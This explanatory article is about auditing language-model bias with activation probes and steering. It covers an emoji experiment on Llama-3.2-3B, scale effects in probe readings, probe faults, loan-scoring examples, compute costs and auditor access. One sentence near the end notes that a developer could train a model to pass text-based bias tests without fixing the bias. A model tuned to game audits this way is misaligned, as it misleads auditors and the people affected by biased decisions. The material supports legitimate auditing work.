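An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested how changing one feature of a message affected probe readings on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It used 520 pairs of messages, made from 48 neutral messages on subjects such as travel and cooking. Adding an emoji changed the gender reading from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages and never from female to male. The average shift was 0.62 logits, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Three other open models showed a similar pattern across edits and attributes.

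The experiment also shows that the relative size of two effects depends on the scale used to measure them. The probe read a neutral message as male with a probability of 0.94. Adding "as a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. On the probability scale, the second phrase seems to have nearly eight times the effect of the first. In logits, the first phrase raised the reading from 2.75 to 5.5 and the second lowered it to 0, so the two effects are equal in size.

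Testing individual phrases can expose a faulty probe too. "My husband and I" raised the probe's male reading to 0.97, slightly above the 0.95 for "My wife and I", although far more women than men have husbands. The probe may be responding partly to male words and not only to the user's gender. The difference could be a quirk of these two phrases, but an accuracy score for the whole test set would not have revealed it.

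A change in a probe's reading doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that reading. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how numbers mentioned in a prompt distort a model's estimates of other quantities. The internal readings correlated with the model's answers, but less strongly than with the numbers in the prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. The study did not examine race or gender, but the same could happen with a gender probe.

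Steering can help test whether a change in the probe's reading affects the answer. In the forum experiment, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading from male to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the extra reassurance disappeared. One conversation is very little evidence, and steering could also have removed other effects of the emoji that lie along the same direction.

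The same three steps would work for loans. Suppose a female name in the loan file moves the probe's gender reading by 0.3 units and lowers the score for "bad" by 2 points. If steering the reading back by 0.3 units restores 1.5 of those points, about three-quarters of the name's effect seems to pass through the direction that the probe reads. The amount of steering matches the shift that a real cue causes, so there is no need to guess what amount is realistic.

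### Cost and access

The number of times an auditor has to run the model depends more on the test's design than on whether the test uses activations.

| Test | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Stated gender, two versions of 1,000 loan profiles | 2,000 |
| Names from 11 bands in 1,000 loan profiles | 11,000 |
| Steering at 11 strengths in 1,000 loan profiles | 11,000 |
| Steering 200 mortgage applications at 24 layers and 7 strengths | 33,600 |
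| Surrogate for cardiovascular risk, ten answers for each of 20,000 patients | 200,000 |

A probe needs little compute by comparison, because one run per text provides the activations for every layer. For 2,000 texts, 48 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors at the last token take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and fitting a logistic regression to them is quick. Finding texts with reliable labels takes the most effort. Steering needs more compute than probing because each combination of strength and layer requires another run, although an auditor who chooses one layer in advance avoids most of these runs.

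Access is usually the greater obstacle. A lender that uses a closed model through an online service can vary the input text but can't read the activations. In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights, activations and gradients. Cyberey and colleagues see their method as a practical way to use such access. They also point out that a developer who expects text-based tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

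Text-based tests can examine the whole service that a lender uses, including hidden instructions and filters, while an auditor with a copy of the weights might test something slightly different. A company could run internal tests on its own model and report what it found, but the auditor would then have to trust the company or find a way to verify the results.

Another option is to study an open model in place of the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* tests whether directions found in open models can help explain closed ones. For race and gender, this would need checking in each case, because similar decisions are not enough to show that one model's activations are a good guide to another's. Gemma and Qwen, for example, made nearly equal mortgage decisions for both groups of names but responded differently to steering.
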